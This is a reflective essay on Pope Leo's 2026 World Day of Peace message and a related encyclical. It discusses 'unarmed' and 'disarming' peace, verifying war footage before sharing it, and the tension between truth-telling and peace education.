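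When Czerny presented the message to the press, he said, "In some ways we have been beaten into accepting the logic of war," according to USCCB's *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope*. The department he headed had already explained in its *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2026* (2025) that an "unarmed" peace does not rest on fear, threats or weapons, and that a "disarming" one resolves conflicts and creates trust.

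The three words suggest separate tasks, though Leo does not assign them. Suppose a student sees a video in which soldiers from a country she dislikes appear to shoot a prisoner. Disarming the heart would mean noticing that she partly hopes the video is real. Disarming the mind would mean checking where and when it was filmed, as she would if the soldiers were from her own country. Disarming her life would mean not posting it until she knows whether it is real, and correcting herself publicly if she gets it wrong. Leo asks for something similar in paragraph 214 of the encyclical, where he tells people to examine the prejudices and aggression in their own words.

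Humility lets a person admit that she may be wrong about the enemy, and love of truth makes her want to find out, even if the answer helps the other side. Someone with both is of little use in an ideological war, which depends on people who repeat what suits them.

But they do not get her all the way to peace. Two governments can agree on every fact about a border and still fight over it. The video may also be genuine, in which case the truth gives her good reason to be angry. Peace needs goodwill too, which is why Czerny joins loving the good to knowing the truth, and Leo quotes Augustine's demanding advice to love even the enemies of peace. Catholic News Service's *Be prophetic sign of communion, fraternity, pope tells Lateran University* reports that when Leo visited the Lateran in November 2025, he asked the university to form people with a passion for both truth and justice.

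The love of truth and the desire for peace sometimes conflict. In his peace message, Leo objects to educational programmes that spread a perception of threats and present security only in terms of arms. But a school in Kharkiv that taught its pupils nothing about threats would be failing them and withholding the truth. In paragraph 218 of the encyclical, Leo proposes a "healthy realism", which means first identifying interests, fears and the balance of power, and then looking for what negotiators can achieve. He also criticises idealists who select the facts that suit them. By that standard, peace educators who play down an invasion also need to disarm their minds.

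Leo writes in paragraph 215 that true peace comes from justice, and in paragraph 216 that neutrality is sometimes wrong. He then asks educators to make room for the voices of victims. He means victims of war, but a university could also invite a content moderator from Nairobi or a man who escaped from a scam compound to speak to its students.
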